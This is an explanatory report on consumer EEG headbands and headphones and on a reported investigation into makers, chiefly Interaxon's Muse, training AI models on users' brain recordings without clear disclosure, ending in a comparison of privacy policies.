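# Consumer EEG Makers and the Training of AI on Users' Brain Data

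## What does a consumer EEG device record, and where does the recording go?

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head. The German psychiatrist Hans Berger made the first human recording in 1924, and for most of the following century EEG was confined to hospitals and university laboratories. Companies now also build the electrodes into headbands, headphones and earbuds that cost a few hundred dollars and are usually used to track sleep, focus or meditation. These products are examples of consumer neurotechnology, which covers devices that record or stimulate the nervous system and are sold directly to the public, without a doctor's involvement.

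With enough users' recordings, the maker of an EEG device can train a brain foundation model, an AI model that learns from large amounts of unlabelled brain recordings and that engineers then adapt to particular tasks. According to Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026), a November 2026 investigation in the journal *Science* found that Interaxon, the Canadian maker of the Muse headband, had trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of users' recordings before its privacy policy disclosed the practice.

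### What the electrodes pick up

An electrode on the scalp records the averaged firing of huge populations of neurons and cannot pick out a single one, according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, a *Nature* feature from November 2025. The signal there is some tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt). Software can use this coarse signal to estimate how alert, tired or anxious someone is. *Mind Your Mind* (Lyreskog, Chneiweiss and colleagues, 2026), a buyers' guide from the ethics committee of the European research network EBRAINS, lists the typical estimates as attention, emotional arousal, fatigue, mental workload, and the response to something like an advertisement. According to the guide, devices now on sale cannot detect thoughts like "I want pizza", though many researchers are working on it.

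On a screen the raw trace looks like noise. Most of the usable information lies in its frequencies, so software splits the trace into bands and measures how strong each one is. Neurable's *How EEG in Headphones Works* (2026), an explainer from a Boston company that makes EEG headphones, gives these bands, in cycles per second (hertz, Hz):

- Delta, 0.5–4 Hz, dominates deep sleep.
- Theta, 4–8 Hz, goes with drowsiness and with storing and retrieving memories.
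- Alpha, 8–13 Hz, goes with relaxed wakefulness.
- Beta, 13–30 Hz, goes with active thinking and alertness, and in excess with anxiety.
- Gamma, 30–80 Hz, goes with complex problem-solving, and also with plain muscle tension.

The borders between frequency bands are conventions. Mind Monitor's *Technical Manual*, for a third-party app that works with Muse headbands, starts alpha at 7.5 Hz and ends gamma at 44 Hz. Two apps that use different borders can report different alpha values for the same head at the same moment. What a change in a band means is also uncertain, since a rise in gamma may come from difficult arithmetic or a clenched jaw.

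Sleep researchers use the same bands, plus a few characteristic shapes in the trace, to divide a night into wakefulness, three depths of non-REM sleep (N1, N2 and N3) and REM sleep, the stage with rapid eye movements and the most vivid dreams. Alpha fades as a person drifts into N1. N2 brings short bursts of faster waves, and N3, which apps call "deep sleep", has large, slow delta waves. In a sleep laboratory, a technician assigns one stage to every 30 seconds of recording. The technician also looks at eye movements and chin muscle tone, because the brainwaves of REM sleep look much like those of light sleep.

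A headband has far fewer electrodes than hospital or research equipment. A routine hospital EEG uses about 19 at standard positions across the scalp, and research caps carry 64, 128 or 256, often with conductive gel under each. A Muse headband has four. According to RRID's *Muse*, an entry in a registry of research equipment, they are at AF7 and AF8 on the forehead and TP9 and TP10 behind the ears. This leaves the top and back of the head uncovered, and four electrodes are too few to work out where in the brain a signal arose.

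Those spots are practical because hair can greatly raise the electrical resistance between a dry electrode and the scalp, according to *Advancements in Wearable EEG Technology* (Farabbi, Palmisciano and colleagues, 2025), and the forehead is hairless. But the forehead is next to the eyes and near the jaw, and the Cockrell School of Engineering at the University of Texas lists eye blinks and muscle movements among the main sources of interference in EEG.

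Still, a few electrodes can detect real effects. Bennett (2026) put six embroidered electrodes into a headband and compared it with a commercial wet-electrode system on ten healthy people. The headband detected the change in alpha when people closed their eyes, and the brain's response to an unexpected sound or image, about as well as the commercial system. The sample was small, and these effects are among the easiest to find with EEG. The result supports the claim that a headband records brain activity, but it is not evidence that any particular app's focus score is accurate.

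### One night, from electrode to server

Take the Muse S Athena, a headband that Interaxon sells partly for sleep tracking. Muse's own product page gives it four EEG channels on the head, plus four auxiliary ones, and developer notes in Docs.rs' *muse-rs 0.1.0* give the rate as 256 samples per second. (The older Muse 2 has the same four channels and rate, according to Tec de Monterrey's *Muse 2 Headband Specifications (Neuronal Tracking)*.) Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so using only the four main channels:

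4 channels × 256 samples × 28,800 seconds = 29,491,200 numbers

Each number is a 14-bit integer, a whole number from 0 to 16,383. According to the developer notes, subtracting 8,192 and multiplying by 0.0885 converts it to microvolts, so a stored value of 8,305 means about 10 microvolts. Raw EEG is a long series of these integers. Packed tightly, the night comes to about 52 megabytes, less than many phones use for a minute of high-definition video. A company therefore has no need to discard the recording to save storage or bandwidth.

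The headband sends these numbers to a phone over Bluetooth. According to a product comparison by Neurosity, a rival maker, the previous Muse S streams raw samples to the phone, where the Muse app scores meditation, stages sleep and calculates focus metrics. A competitor's account deserves some caution, but this one is consistent with Tec de Monterrey's report that the Mind Monitor app can record unprocessed microvolts from the Muse 2.

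Software then reduces the data by dropping stretches that are too noisy, computing the strength of each band, and feeding the result to an algorithm that returns a score. According to Neurosity's *What are snapshots?*, 2,000 raw data points from its device become one "snapshot" each second, which holds the time and a focus or calm score between 0.0 and 1.0. At one score per second, the Muse night would leave 28,800 scores. At one sleep stage per 30 seconds, it would leave 960 labels, each summarizing 30,720 raw numbers.

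Some of these derived scores are better grounded than others. "Deep sleep" has an agreed laboratory standard, so anyone with a sleep lab can check a headband against it, but "focus" has no such standard. In the *Frequently Asked Questions* for its discontinued MW75 Neuro headphones, Neurable takes its definition of focus from the psychologist Gloria Mark and grades it from 0 to 100, with scores up to 30 counting as low. It also tells owners that the headphones may need a few hours of sessions to adjust to a person's brain patterns. Another company's algorithm could score the same minute differently.

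Anyone who holds the raw signal can compute every score in the current app and in later versions, including measures nobody had thought of when the recording was made, but nobody can rebuild the waveform from the scores. This makes the raw signal the valuable part for training AI. A company that says "we store your data" therefore tells customers very little unless it specifies which data. The term neural data usually covers both the recordings and the measures computed from them, though legal definitions differ.

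What finally reaches a company's servers depends on the maker:

- BrainBit keeps the raw signal on the phone. In BrainBit's *Privacy Policy for Mind Tracker BCI* (2026), the company states that raw EEG "does not leave your device" and that the phone deletes the processed data behind the app's graphs within two days. The servers do receive markers of states such as stress and relaxation, training results, and the frequency at which the person's alpha rhythm peaks.
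- Neurable's MW75 Neuro held focus metrics in the headphones until a session ended, then sent them to the app and to the company's servers. In Neurable's *Privacy Policy* (2024), the company undertakes to collect raw EEG only from users who opt in. It lists focus data without that condition.
- EMOTIV, whose headsets researchers use for experiments, saves raw EEG, performance metrics and motion data to its cloud automatically.
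- Neurosity stores scores if the user has turned on activity logging, and states that it does not store brainwaves.

BrainBit's design prevents the company from training a model on the waveform, because the company never receives it. The design does less to protect privacy in the ordinary sense, because the servers hold the user's stress and relaxation markers along with their name, email address, age and sex. Those markers would be far easier for an employer or an insurer to use than a waveform of 29 million integers.

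### Who makes the devices, and why they count as wellness products

The *Neurotech consumer market atlas*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, has the best available count of neurotechnology companies. It covers 271 companies that work only in this field, and classes 153 as consumer firms and 118 as medical. Nearly 64% of the consumer firms rely on EEG, compared with 26% of the medical ones. Wellness and fitness is the largest consumer segment, with 52 companies; another 32 make gaming and virtual-reality electronics, and 31 make research tools. The count excludes general electronics companies such as Apple, which patented a design for EEG sensors in its AirPods earphones in 2023. It also doesn't cover how many devices each firm has sold.

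Dry electrodes, which need no gel, made the consumer EEG market possible. Consumer brands adopted them in 2007, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The brands also used fewer channels and accepted a poorer signal to make devices that people would wear.

Consumer EEG devices now cost about as much as good headphones. Wareable reported that the Muse S Athena launched at $475 and was marketed for focus, mental resilience and sleep. Barr (2026), in *I Let a Brain-Scanning Headset 'Prime' My Focus*, tried a gaming headset that Neurable developed with HP's HyperX brand. In October 2026 Neurable opened preorders for the $499 Neurable One, ordinary-looking noise-cancelling headphones with 12 EEG sensors. Pero (2026), in *Neurable's Wireless Headphones Track How Close Your Brain Is to Burnout*, was unsure how accurate they would be, but highlighted that they record passively for as long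 as the owner wears them, whereas earlier models recorded only in sessions the owner started. Neurable processes the data in its cloud and keeps it for up to 18 months, though users can ask for deletion at any time, according to IT之家's *Neurable One头戴式耳机发布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch.

None of these makers presents its product as medical. BrainBit calls its app a wellness application, and the American Psychiatric Association's evaluation of the Muse app quotes Interaxon's statement that the headband "is not a medical device". Regulators look largely at what a company claims its product does, so a maker that promises to diagnose epilepsy generally has to meet medical-device rules on safety and effectiveness, often through clinical trials. If the maker instead promises better focus, it can generally sell much the same electrodes without meeting those rules, and far sooner.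 The Centre for Future Generations describes a grey zone between these two kinds of claim, with slogans such as "Reduce stress in four minutes".

The wellness label also affects how the recordings are protected. Lyreskog and colleagues warn that products sold as consumer electronics often fall outside the stricter privacy rules for clinical records, such as the American health-privacy law HIPAA. As a result, the same brainwave recording can have weaker protection when a headband maker holds it than when a hospital does.

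### Without a name, and with permission

Companies that reuse recordings usually say that the data no longer includes anyone's name and that users agreed. Both reassurances depend on terms that people use loosely.

De-identified data has had direct identifiers, such as names and email addresses, removed. Interaxon says it did this to the Muse recordings, Tech Times UK reported. The recording itself stays the same, and it may still be possible to trace it to a person. Data is anonymous only if nobody can reasonably trace it to a person, which depends on what is left in the data and what else a determined searcher could compare it with.

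Privacy policies tend not to distinguish de-identified data from anonymized data. In its 2024 policy, Neurable describes a single procedure for making "de-identified and/or anonymized data", which is to remove the information that makes the data identifiable. It also promises not to try to re-identify the data. That promise is useful, but it concerns the company's conduct and would be unnecessary if re-identification were impossible. Lyreskog and colleagues advise treating brain data as a sensitive fingerprint even when a company labels it anonymized.

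"Users agreed" can mean three different things. With notice, the company tells users about a practice. With an opt-out, the company goes ahead unless the user objects. With an opt-in, or explicit consent, the user agrees to a stated use by a separate, deliberate act.

A company can provide one of these without another. BrainBit gives fairly detailed notice but treats use of the app as agreement to all of it. A customer who objects to one item can write to the company to have particular health data deleted, but the app has no button for that. Conversely, a company can put a working off-switch deep in a settings menu without telling users what it switches off. An opt-in, however, requires notice, because people can't agree to a use they have never heard of.

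Neurable separates the steps more clearly than most companies. It states in its *Terms of Service* that accepting the terms is not consent to the collection or sharing of neural data, and that the app asks for that consent separately. Lyreskog and colleagues want separate consent for each purpose, and they distrust the phrase "for algorithm training" when it has no opt-in of its own. Someone who turns on raw EEG collection to get a better focus score has agreed to that use, but the wording next to the switch determines whether they have also agreed to AI training.

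## What did the Science investigation find?

*Science* reviewed 57 companies that collect brain data and found that only six explicitly promised not to sell it. It also found that several makers of consumer devices were training AI on customers' recordings without disclosing this in their original privacy policies. The best-documented cases are Interaxon and the headset maker EMOTIV. For the other companies, the findings mostly concern what their privacy policies permit, which may be more than the companies actually do.

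### Who investigated, and how

*Science* worked with the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network, according to *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*, a Tom's Hardware news report from November 9, 2026. The Pulitzer Center is an American nonprofit that funds journalism. Bradbury (2026) described the investigation as a year long in *Muse sleep band users weren't told their brain data was training AI*, an article for the security company Malwarebytes.

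The likely reporter is Jonathan Moens, a freelance science and investigative journalist based in Italy. The Pulitzer Center's October 2025 announcement, *New Cohort of Fellows Will Ask the 'Tough Questions' About AI*, lists Moens among eight journalists with ten-month fellowships, and as the only one working with *Science*. This is an inference, because the announcement doesn't give Moens's topic. The dates fit, since people were discussing the story on X by November 8, 2026, just over a year later.

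Fellows receive money, training, and help with data and research. The funders include the Open Society Foundations, Luminate and the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab. The center chose these journalists to ask "tough questions" about AI, and its page for the project is titled *The Global Harvesting of Brain Data*. Investigative reporters normally start from a suspicion. Their counts can still be accurate, but the choice of companies matters more, because a reporter looking for bad practice could easily end up with a list of the worst offenders.

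According to the coverage, the investigators read the privacy policies of the 57 companies and also questioned companies directly. Interaxon rewrote its policy after receiving their questions.

It is not clear from the coverage how the investigators chose the 57 companies. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), an earlier review, covered 30, so this sample is nearly twice as large. But even if all 57 were among the 153 consumer firms counted by the Centre for Future Generations, they would make up only 37% of that total. The percentages below therefore describe only these 57 companies, and the industry as a whole could be better or worse.

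It would also help to know who decided the unclear cases, because privacy policies are often vague. Two careful readers can disagree about whether "we do not sell your personal information" covers a brainwave recording with the user's name removed. The Pulitzer Center says its fellows will share their reporting methods and tools, so a fuller account may follow.

### What the 57 policies said

Bradbury gives four counts, and Tech Times UK repeats them:

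| Finding | Companies | Share of 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly said they would not sell users' brain data | 6 | 11% |
| Allow brain data to pass to a new owner if the company is acquired | more than two-thirds, so at least 39 | at least 68% |
| Had a privacy policy only for website visitors | 11 | 19% |
| Had no privacy policy at all | 4 | 7% |

The 51 companies in the first row did not explicitly rule out selling brain data, but that doesn't mean they sell it. Some may never have considered selling, and others may want to keep the option. A customer can't tell which from the policy, and that is a fair complaint against all 51.

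Even a company that explicitly promises not to sell users' recordings can keep them on its own servers, train a model on them, and sell access to the model. The promise is useful to someone worried about data brokers, but it doesn't protect users from the practice that made the investigation news, which was training AI on their brain data.

The promise may also fail when somebody buys the company. The new owner typically takes over the servers and everything on them, and most of the 57 policies allow for this. A customer who trusted a small meditation company could find that an advertising company or an insurer now holds several years of their sleep recordings. The data may be a large part of what the buyer is paying for. According to a post by SELF, an account on X, Interaxon told *Science* that brain data is "the most valuable part of the company". The quotation is secondhand, but the reasoning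 is plausible, since another company can copy a four-electrode headband much more easily than it can collect years of recordings.

Acquisition clauses are standard in privacy policies of all kinds, and the counts suggest that they are nearly universal here too. Fifteen companies had either no policy or one that covered only their website, which leaves 42 with a policy that could cover the device. If only those 42 could have had a clause about brain data, at least 39 of them allowed the transfer. This assumes that the investigators did not count a company as allowing transfers merely because it had no rule against them. So a customer who wants to avoid such a clause has very few companies to choose from, and the clause is poor evidence that a particular company plans to sell itself for its data.

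Of the four findings, the 11 privacy policies that covered only the company's website may be the most misleading. Such policies typically deal with things like cookies and newsletter sign-ups. Someone who checks for a privacy policy before buying a headband will find one and may reasonably assume that it applies to the headband. The gap is more obvious at the four companies that had no policy.

The four counts cover sale, acquisition and whether a relevant policy exists, but not AI training. They don't show how many of the 57 companies have trained a model on users' recordings, or how many have told their users about it.

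### Testing the headline numbers

Tom's Hardware reported that consumer companies have accumulated "tens of millions of hours" of EEG, the largest number in the coverage, and that several are using their recordings to build brain foundation models. Its headline put the number next to the statement that sleep trackers are using brainwaves to train AI, so a reader could easily mistake the amount accumulated for the amount used in training.

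The total of "tens of millions" of hours is plausible, since about 3,400 people wearing a headband for eight hours every night would produce ten million hours in a year. But the amount known to have been used for training is far smaller. Interaxon's 50,000 hours are 0.5% of ten million, the lowest total that "tens of millions" could mean. The amount used for training is certainly higher than 50,000 hours, because EMOTIV also trained a model on some of its users' recordings, but how much higher is unknown.

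*同意看睡眠報告不等於授權腦波 穿戴裝置蒐集數千萬小時隱私訓練AI*, a Taiwanese report by 許 (2026), describes a seizure-detection system that the startup Piramidal developed with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, using more than four million hours of EEG. In early research, the system detected 90% of seizures. The EEG data amounts to 80 times what Interaxon used, but nothing in the report suggests that it came from consumer headbands. The report nevertheless covers the system under a heading about users being kept in the dark, which could lead readers to connect the two.

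The reports also differ on how many companies are involved. Tom's Hardware says "several" companies train models without having spelled this out in their policies, while 許 says most of them fail to disclose it. Neither gives a count. "Several" is safer because a handful of cases would support it, while "most" would require knowing how many companies train models at all.

Another claim about the investigation is that about a third of makers do not disclose how they handle brain data. The source of this figure could not be traced. It most likely refers to the 11 companies with website-only policies and the four with none, but those 15 are 26% of the 57 companies, closer to a quarter. Someone may also have inferred it from the finding that more than two-thirds of companies allow a transfer in an acquisition, which leaves fewer than a third that do not. But a company that doesn't allow transfers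 may still disclose its practices. Until a source turns up, 26% is the better figure, and it applies only to companies without a policy that covers the device. A policy that covers the device can still leave out AI training, as Interaxon's did.

"Sleep tracker" is too broad a term for the devices involved. Leong (2026) used it in a headline for the technology site HotHardware, "Your Sleep Tracker May Have A Hidden Side Gig Training AI Brain Models". Most people's sleep tracker is a watch or ring that estimates sleep from movement and pulse. Those devices raise their own privacy questions, but they have no EEG electrodes, so their makers have no brainwave data to train AI on. Leong also wrote that "our thoughts" are in a regulatory blind spot, but consumer headbands can't read thoughts.

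### What other reports added

The *Science* story spread quickly. Tom's Hardware and HotHardware covered it on November 9, Malwarebytes on November 11 and Tech Times UK on November 12, and a Taiwanese site reprinted 許's report on November 13. All of these reports go back to the same investigation, and some also draw on each other. Leong links to Tom's Hardware, and Tech Times UK cites Malwarebytes. The reports therefore don't independently confirm the findings, and a matching count in two of them shows little more than that both copied it correctly.

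Some of the most alarming material in these reports comes from elsewhere. The main example is the claim that a recording can identify a person even without a name. To support it, Bradbury brought in a 2026 study from the University of South-Eastern Norway, which warns that EEG recordings can contain sensitive information specific to a patient. Tech Times UK added three more pieces of research:

- a 2018 Korea University study that identified people from their resting brainwaves with a mean accuracy of 88.4%, but had only 17 participants
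- work at Ben-Gurion University on inferring personality and cognitive ability from resting brain activity
- a University of Southern California paper on anonymizing EEG, which discusses possible links to mental health, neurological conditions and past substance use

This research is relevant, but as Tech Times UK points out, it does not establish what anyone could learn from a Muse headband's few electrodes. Some of it may still turn out to apply to headbands.

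Some claims also became stronger as they spread. Bradbury wrote that removing the influence of users' data from a trained model is "extremely difficult", without attributing this to *Science*. Tech Times UK then cited this claim as part of Malwarebytes' account of the investigation. SELF wrote in a post that the data "can't realistically be taken back out". It also wrote that brainwave recordings alone can identify people, without the caveats about small studies or clinical equipment.

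Bradbury mentioned seizure patterns as an example of what a model trained on brainwaves might learn to recognize. Tech Times UK added that the investigation did not establish that Interaxon's model can do this. Without that correction, a reader might think the company had secretly built a medical detector or could already tell which of its customers have epilepsy.

### What the investigation did not show

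The reported findings include no case of anyone tracing a Muse recording back to a named person, of a user losing a job, an insurance policy or anything else because of a recording, or of a company selling recordings. The acquisition clauses show that a transfer could happen, but the coverage does not describe one.

Harm may still have occurred. If an insurer bought recordings and quietly used them to set prices, the people affected would probably never find out, and a review of privacy policies could not uncover it. Investigators would need contracts, internal records or a whistleblower to find that kind of harm.

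The investigation established a failure to notify users. The case against Interaxon is strong because the company acknowledged to *Science* that users should be explicitly informed, so the case doesn't depend on how anyone reads a vague policy. Tom's Hardware's headline describes the training as happening "without explicit user consent", which is also fair, since an opt-in requires notice. The companies involved did not necessarily all break the law, since the rules differ from place to place.

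### Reactions

Apart from Interaxon's and EMOTIV's replies, most of the published reaction comes from journalists and privacy advocates. Bradbury called research into uses such as seizure detection laudable, provided that companies first tell the people whose recordings they use. The article advises owners to read the privacy policy and ask the company about opting out and deleting their data. This advice is sensible, but 15 of the companies have no relevant policy for owners to read.

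Leong saw the affair as a sign that the "free wellness trade-off" has become dangerously invasive. The phrase fits free apps better than these devices. People may at least suspect that a free service is funded by their data, but a customer who has spent $475 on a headband has more reason to think they have already paid for the product.

The Science article reports a more precise objection from experts it does not name, who say that agreeing to let a device record your sleep so that you can see a report is not the same as agreeing to AI training. A company could answer that both uses improve the product, because a better model may produce better sleep reports. That answer is reasonably convincing for a model that only classifies sleep stages, but less so for a brain foundation model, whose later uses may have nothing to do with the customer's sleep.

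SELF went further and argued that if a company can access the data, its privacy policy is only a promise. This slightly understates the protection a policy gives, because in many countries a company that breaks its published policy can face legal action. But the 57 policies lend some support to the argument, since most of them allow the recordings to end up with a company the customer never chose.

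## What happened to the recordings of Muse users?

Interaxon has collected brainwave recordings from Muse users since 2014. Its first large study used recordings only from people who had opted in to research, but a later one relied on the company's general privacy policy instead. By March 2025 Interaxon had trained an AI model on users' recordings and was advertising the model in press releases, but its privacy policy didn't mention AI training until *Science* asked about it.

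### From an opt-in to a general policy

Ariel Garten, Trevor Coleman and Chris Aimone founded Interaxon in Toronto in 2007 and released the first Muse headband in May 2014, according to the encyclopedia article *Muse (headband)*. Its app turned a user's EEG into the sound of wind and waves, which grew louder as their mind wandered. Each session could also add data to a research database.

Hashemi, Pino and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing Population EEG Dynamics throughout Adulthood*, used that database to study how brainwaves change with age. The team came from McMaster University in Ontario and from Interaxon. They analysed recordings from 6,029 adults who had used the headband between May 2014 and January 2015 and had opted into a research programme in the app. They found, among other things, that the alpha rhythm slows gradually from year to year. ScienceBlog's *Mind reader* reported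 that users could choose to share their EEG for research "on a secure, anonymous basis", and that Interaxon made the database available to qualified researchers. By then the database held more than ten times as many people as the 2016 study had included.

"Research" is a broad purpose, but these users had at least made a separate decision to take part. The next large study cited a weaker basis for consent. In *Do try this at home* (2024), Banville, Abou Jaoude and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to estimate age from the meditation and sleep recordings of more than 5,200 Muse users. According to the paper, people accepted the July 2020 privacy policy when they used the headband, and this ensured their informed consent to scientific research. The paper mentions no separate opt-in, though the app may have had one.

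### The Foundational Brain Model

Interaxon's interest in AI predates the model by several years. In January 2021 it issued a press release, *New Deep Learning Discovery Paves Way for AI Interpretation of Brainwave Data*, about work by Hubert Banville, then a doctoral student and a researcher at the company. According to a post on the company blog, *Interpreting Brain Data Is Hard. Here's How Machine Learning Could Help*, most EEG recordings go unused because labelling them requires neurologists or sleep specialists, who are scarce and expensive. Banville's team found that software could learn from the unlabelled recordings, and that this raised accuracy by up to 20% compared with using a small labelled set alone. The finding was valuable to Interaxon because it had a huge store of unlabelled recordings.

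The model appeared in March 2025, when Muse, the brand name Interaxon uses in its press releases, launched the Muse S Athena headband. In the release, Muse credited the headband's feedback to a "Foundational Brain Model" trained on more than 80,000 sessions. In a longer announcement in June, Muse described a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and listed uses well beyond meditation. The model would group people by brain patterns that may reflect early cognitive decline and pick out anomalies that may point to emerging neurological problems. Engineers could adapt it for mental health or digital therapeutics "without costly new datasets".

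Much of the business case is in that last phrase. New datasets are costly because someone has to recruit and record people, whereas Muse customers bought the headband and recorded themselves. The listed uses are ambitions, and the announcement contains no results for any of them. The only achievement it reports is matching expert scorers at sleep staging.

### 50,000 hours or a billion minutes?

Interaxon's statements about the training data differ from each other and from the figure in the *Science* investigation. The October 2025 entry in this table comes from Muse's press release *Sleep, by Design* (2025).

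| Date | Source | Data behind the model |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Muse press release | Trained on over 80,000 sessions |
| June 2025 | Muse press release | Over 1 billion minutes from more than 16 million sessions "underpins" it |
| October 2025 | Muse press release | Trained on over 1 billion minutes from millions of sessions |
| November 2026 | Reports of the *Science* investigation | Trained on about 50,000 hours |

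A billion minutes is about 16.7 million hours, so the 50,000 hours that Interaxon acknowledged to *Science* are 0.3% of the advertised amount. "Underpins" is vague enough to fit either number, but a model trained on 50,000 hours of data was not "trained on" a billion minutes. IEEE Spectrum also reported in mid-2025 that the model had been trained on over a billion minutes of data from Muse users.

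The March figure fits the investigation much better. Spread over 80,000 sessions, 50,000 hours comes to 37.5 minutes each. In the samples that Banville and colleagues used, meditation sessions averaged about 14 minutes and overnight recordings about 457, so the average would be 37.5 minutes if roughly one in every 19 sessions were overnight. This is a rough check because those samples left out short and noisy recordings. The two figures could easily describe the same training set, but the check doesn't confirm that they do.

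If they do, the simplest explanation is that Interaxon trained on a small selection and later quoted the size of the whole database in its publicity. The October statement would then be wrong by a factor of more than 300.

Alternatively, there may have been more than one model. IEEE Spectrum called the June version "reworked", and Interaxon may have retrained it on far more data than the March version. In that case, the 50,000 hours might apply only to the earlier model, and the investigation's figure would be too low. Or the company may have used most of the database for pretraining, in which a model first learns general patterns, and 50,000 selected hours for a later stage. Both sides could then call their number the training data.

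Noise alone can't account for the difference. Hashemi and colleagues discarded 47% of the sessions in their database as too noisy, but a similar cut would still leave nearly nine million of Interaxon's 16.7 million hours. The company would have had to reject 99.7% of them to get down to 50,000.

No direct evidence supports any of these explanations. Interaxon also had reasons to give buyers and research partners a large number and an investigative reporter a small one. The billion minutes looks like a rounded slogan, because the company gave the same "over 1 billion" in March 2025 and in July 2026, although customers kept recording in between. If the figure is roughly right, Interaxon alone holds a large part of the "tens of millions of hours" that the investigation attributed to all consumer companies combined.

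How likely it is that a Muse owner's recordings were used depends on this difference. On the Muse website, Interaxon claims more than 500,000 members, or about 32 sessions per member. If it used every session its chosen users had recorded, 80,000 sessions could have come from about 2,500 people. If it used one session per person, they came from 80,000 people. If it trained on the whole database, it used recordings from nearly every member.

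### Telling the press, but not the users

Interaxon announced the model to journalists at least three times in 2025, and Aimone told IEEE Spectrum that the company had collected "an enormous pile of data". More than a year before the investigation came out, readers of that article knew that Muse users' recordings had trained an AI model. *Science* added that the privacy policy had left this out, and also published a much smaller figure for the amount of data and an admission from the company.

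Interaxon has only a weak claim to have told people about the training. Somebody who bought a headband in 2016 to learn to meditate has no reason to follow a business newswire. The company also told customers in a Muse blog post that its billion-minute dataset "fuels" the Athena's feedback. But the post promotes a new headband, and a customer could read it without realizing that their own sessions might be in the dataset. The publicity also came after the training, when it was too late for anyone to object.

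Interaxon also can't easily claim ignorance. Its chief marketing officer, Nadia Kumentas, described brain activity as a language that foundation models can learn in the June 2025 announcement. About 17 months later, the press quoted her agreeing that users should have been told.

Asking people first would have been practical, at least for the smaller amount of data. Interaxon runs a programme called Muse Labs, in which owners opt in to studies. On the programme's page, the company describes a past study in which it trained AI to recognize sleep stages, using more than 9,000 hours of data from more than 150 participants, or about 60 hours each. At that rate, collecting 50,000 hours would have taken about 830 volunteers, or perhaps twice as many if half the recordings were too noisy. Over 6,000 people had opted into research within nine months of the first headband's release.

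Volunteers might differ from ordinary customers, and a model trained on fewer people might work less well for everyone else, but a company that had recruited research volunteers since 2014 was well placed to handle these problems. By the same arithmetic, collecting 16.7 million hours would take about 278,000 volunteers, more than half of the membership, so a company that wanted to use all the recordings would have had a strong reason not to ask users to volunteer.

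### The reply and the new policy

Tom's Hardware quoted Interaxon as telling *Science*, "We agree users should be explicitly informed." This is a clear concession, but only about informing users. The coverage does not quote Kumentas as saying that Interaxon should have asked for permission.

Muse's new privacy policy discloses the training of AI on user data, but news reports paraphrase the clause differently. Bradbury wrote that de-identified data "is used" to train machine-learning models, while Tech Times UK wrote that it "could be used". The first wording would disclose a current practice, whereas the second would only reserve the right to start one. The coverage doesn't reproduce the old or the new policy, or say when the policy changed.

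Interaxon might have defended the old policy by pointing out that users had consented to scientific research. That argument has some force for a study like the one by Banville and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on users' recordings under that consent and published the results in a scientific journal. It's much weaker for a model that the company built into a commercial product and promoted to drug companies, because few people would understand "scientific research" to include that. Kumentas's reply suggests that Interaxon did not insist on this defense.

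None of the reports describes a way for Muse users to refuse AI training while keeping the headband, or to have past recordings left out of future training. They also don't mention whether deleting a recording from an account removes it from the company's training sets. Even if it does, the existing model has already been trained on it. The new clause is therefore most useful to people who haven't bought a headband yet. The coverage mentions no ruling on whether the old policy met Canadian privacy law.

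### What Interaxon removed, and what may remain

According to 许, Interaxon removed names, email addresses and other identifying information before training. 许 doesn't specify what the other information was, so each recording may have kept the person's age, sex and location, the date and time, or a code linking it to the same person's other recordings.

The company's research database did keep some of these details. Hashemi and colleagues had users' ages, sexes and self-reported locations, and needed the locations to filter out electrical hum at the right frequency for each continent. Banville and colleagues also had age and sex. They followed eight people over periods of 153 to 529 days, and could tell that 138 people appeared in both their main meditation set and their main sleep set. To do this, they needed the database to have a lasting label for each person, even if it was just a random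 number.

The AI work may have used such labels too. *Neural Representation Learning in the Wild*, a talk by Abou Jaoude, Aimone and colleagues hosted by Microsoft, described training on Muse's consumer data with "participant-level contrastive learning". Methods of this type generally teach a model to treat recordings from one person as alike and recordings from different people as different, which requires a way to identify recordings from the same person. It's unclear from the talk's summary whether the Foundational Brain Model was trained this way.

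Muse was still linking sessions to individuals a few months before the *Science* article. In a July press release, *Older Adults Who Brain-Trained Regularly Outperformed Sporadic Users Decades Younger* (2026), the company matched about 53,000 training sessions from 189 users aged 31 to 83 with the same people's results on an attention test. It also announced that its app would soon show members their "brain age", which the company estimates with a foundation model to within about seven years of their real age.

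Banville and colleagues call the database "anonymized", and ScienceBlog described the original research programme as "anonymous". Reports of the new policy use "de-identified", which is more accurate because a lasting code can still link a recording to hundreds of others from the same person.

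## What do other makers' privacy policies say about training AI?

EMOTIV, Neurable and Neurosity, like Interaxon, have published privacy policies that don't mention AI training. A customer could read any of these policies in full without realizing that the company may train a model on their brainwaves. EMOTIV's policy took effect in July 2025, five months after its chief executive announced a brain foundation model. Neurable's and Neurosity's policies let the companies use recordings to improve their products. All three companies exempt de-identified data from most of their promises.

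### Three policies on the same points

The table compares the privacy policies of EMOTIV (effective July 3, 2025), Neurable (August 30, 2024) and Neurosity (September 10, 2019). It also includes Neurable's terms of service, revised on October 30, 2026 and effective a month later.

| | EMOTIV, 2025 | Neurable, 2024, with new terms from 2026 | Neurosity, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI training named? | No, only use to "improve the Services" | Not in the policy; the new terms mention improving "models and features" | No, only "product enhancement" |
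| Does the user opt in or out? | Accepting the license counts as agreement; some apps offer an opt-out, which restricts the service | Opt-in for raw EEG; the new terms promise a separate request for consent to collect neural data | Using the app is enough; opt-in for an outside research program |
| De-identified data | EEG counts as non-personal from the start | The company may use and share it; the new terms restrict sharing | The company may use it and give it to researchers |
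| Sale | No promise not to sell | No general promise not to sell | No sale of personal information without consent, with exceptions |
| Transfer if the company is acquired | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deletion | Recordings may remain without the name | De-identified data may remain in use | De-identified data may remain in use |

Two of these privacy policies are probably out of date. EMOTIV has reportedly changed its policy since 2025. Neurable has probably replaced its 2024 policy too, because that policy doesn't include the 18-month storage limit reported at the launch of the Neurable One headphones. Neurosity's policy was still on its website in 2025, six years after it took effect.

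Of the three companies, Neurable gives users the most control at the start, because it has none of a user's raw EEG on its servers to train on unless that user opts in to collection.

### EMOTIV's Large Brain Model

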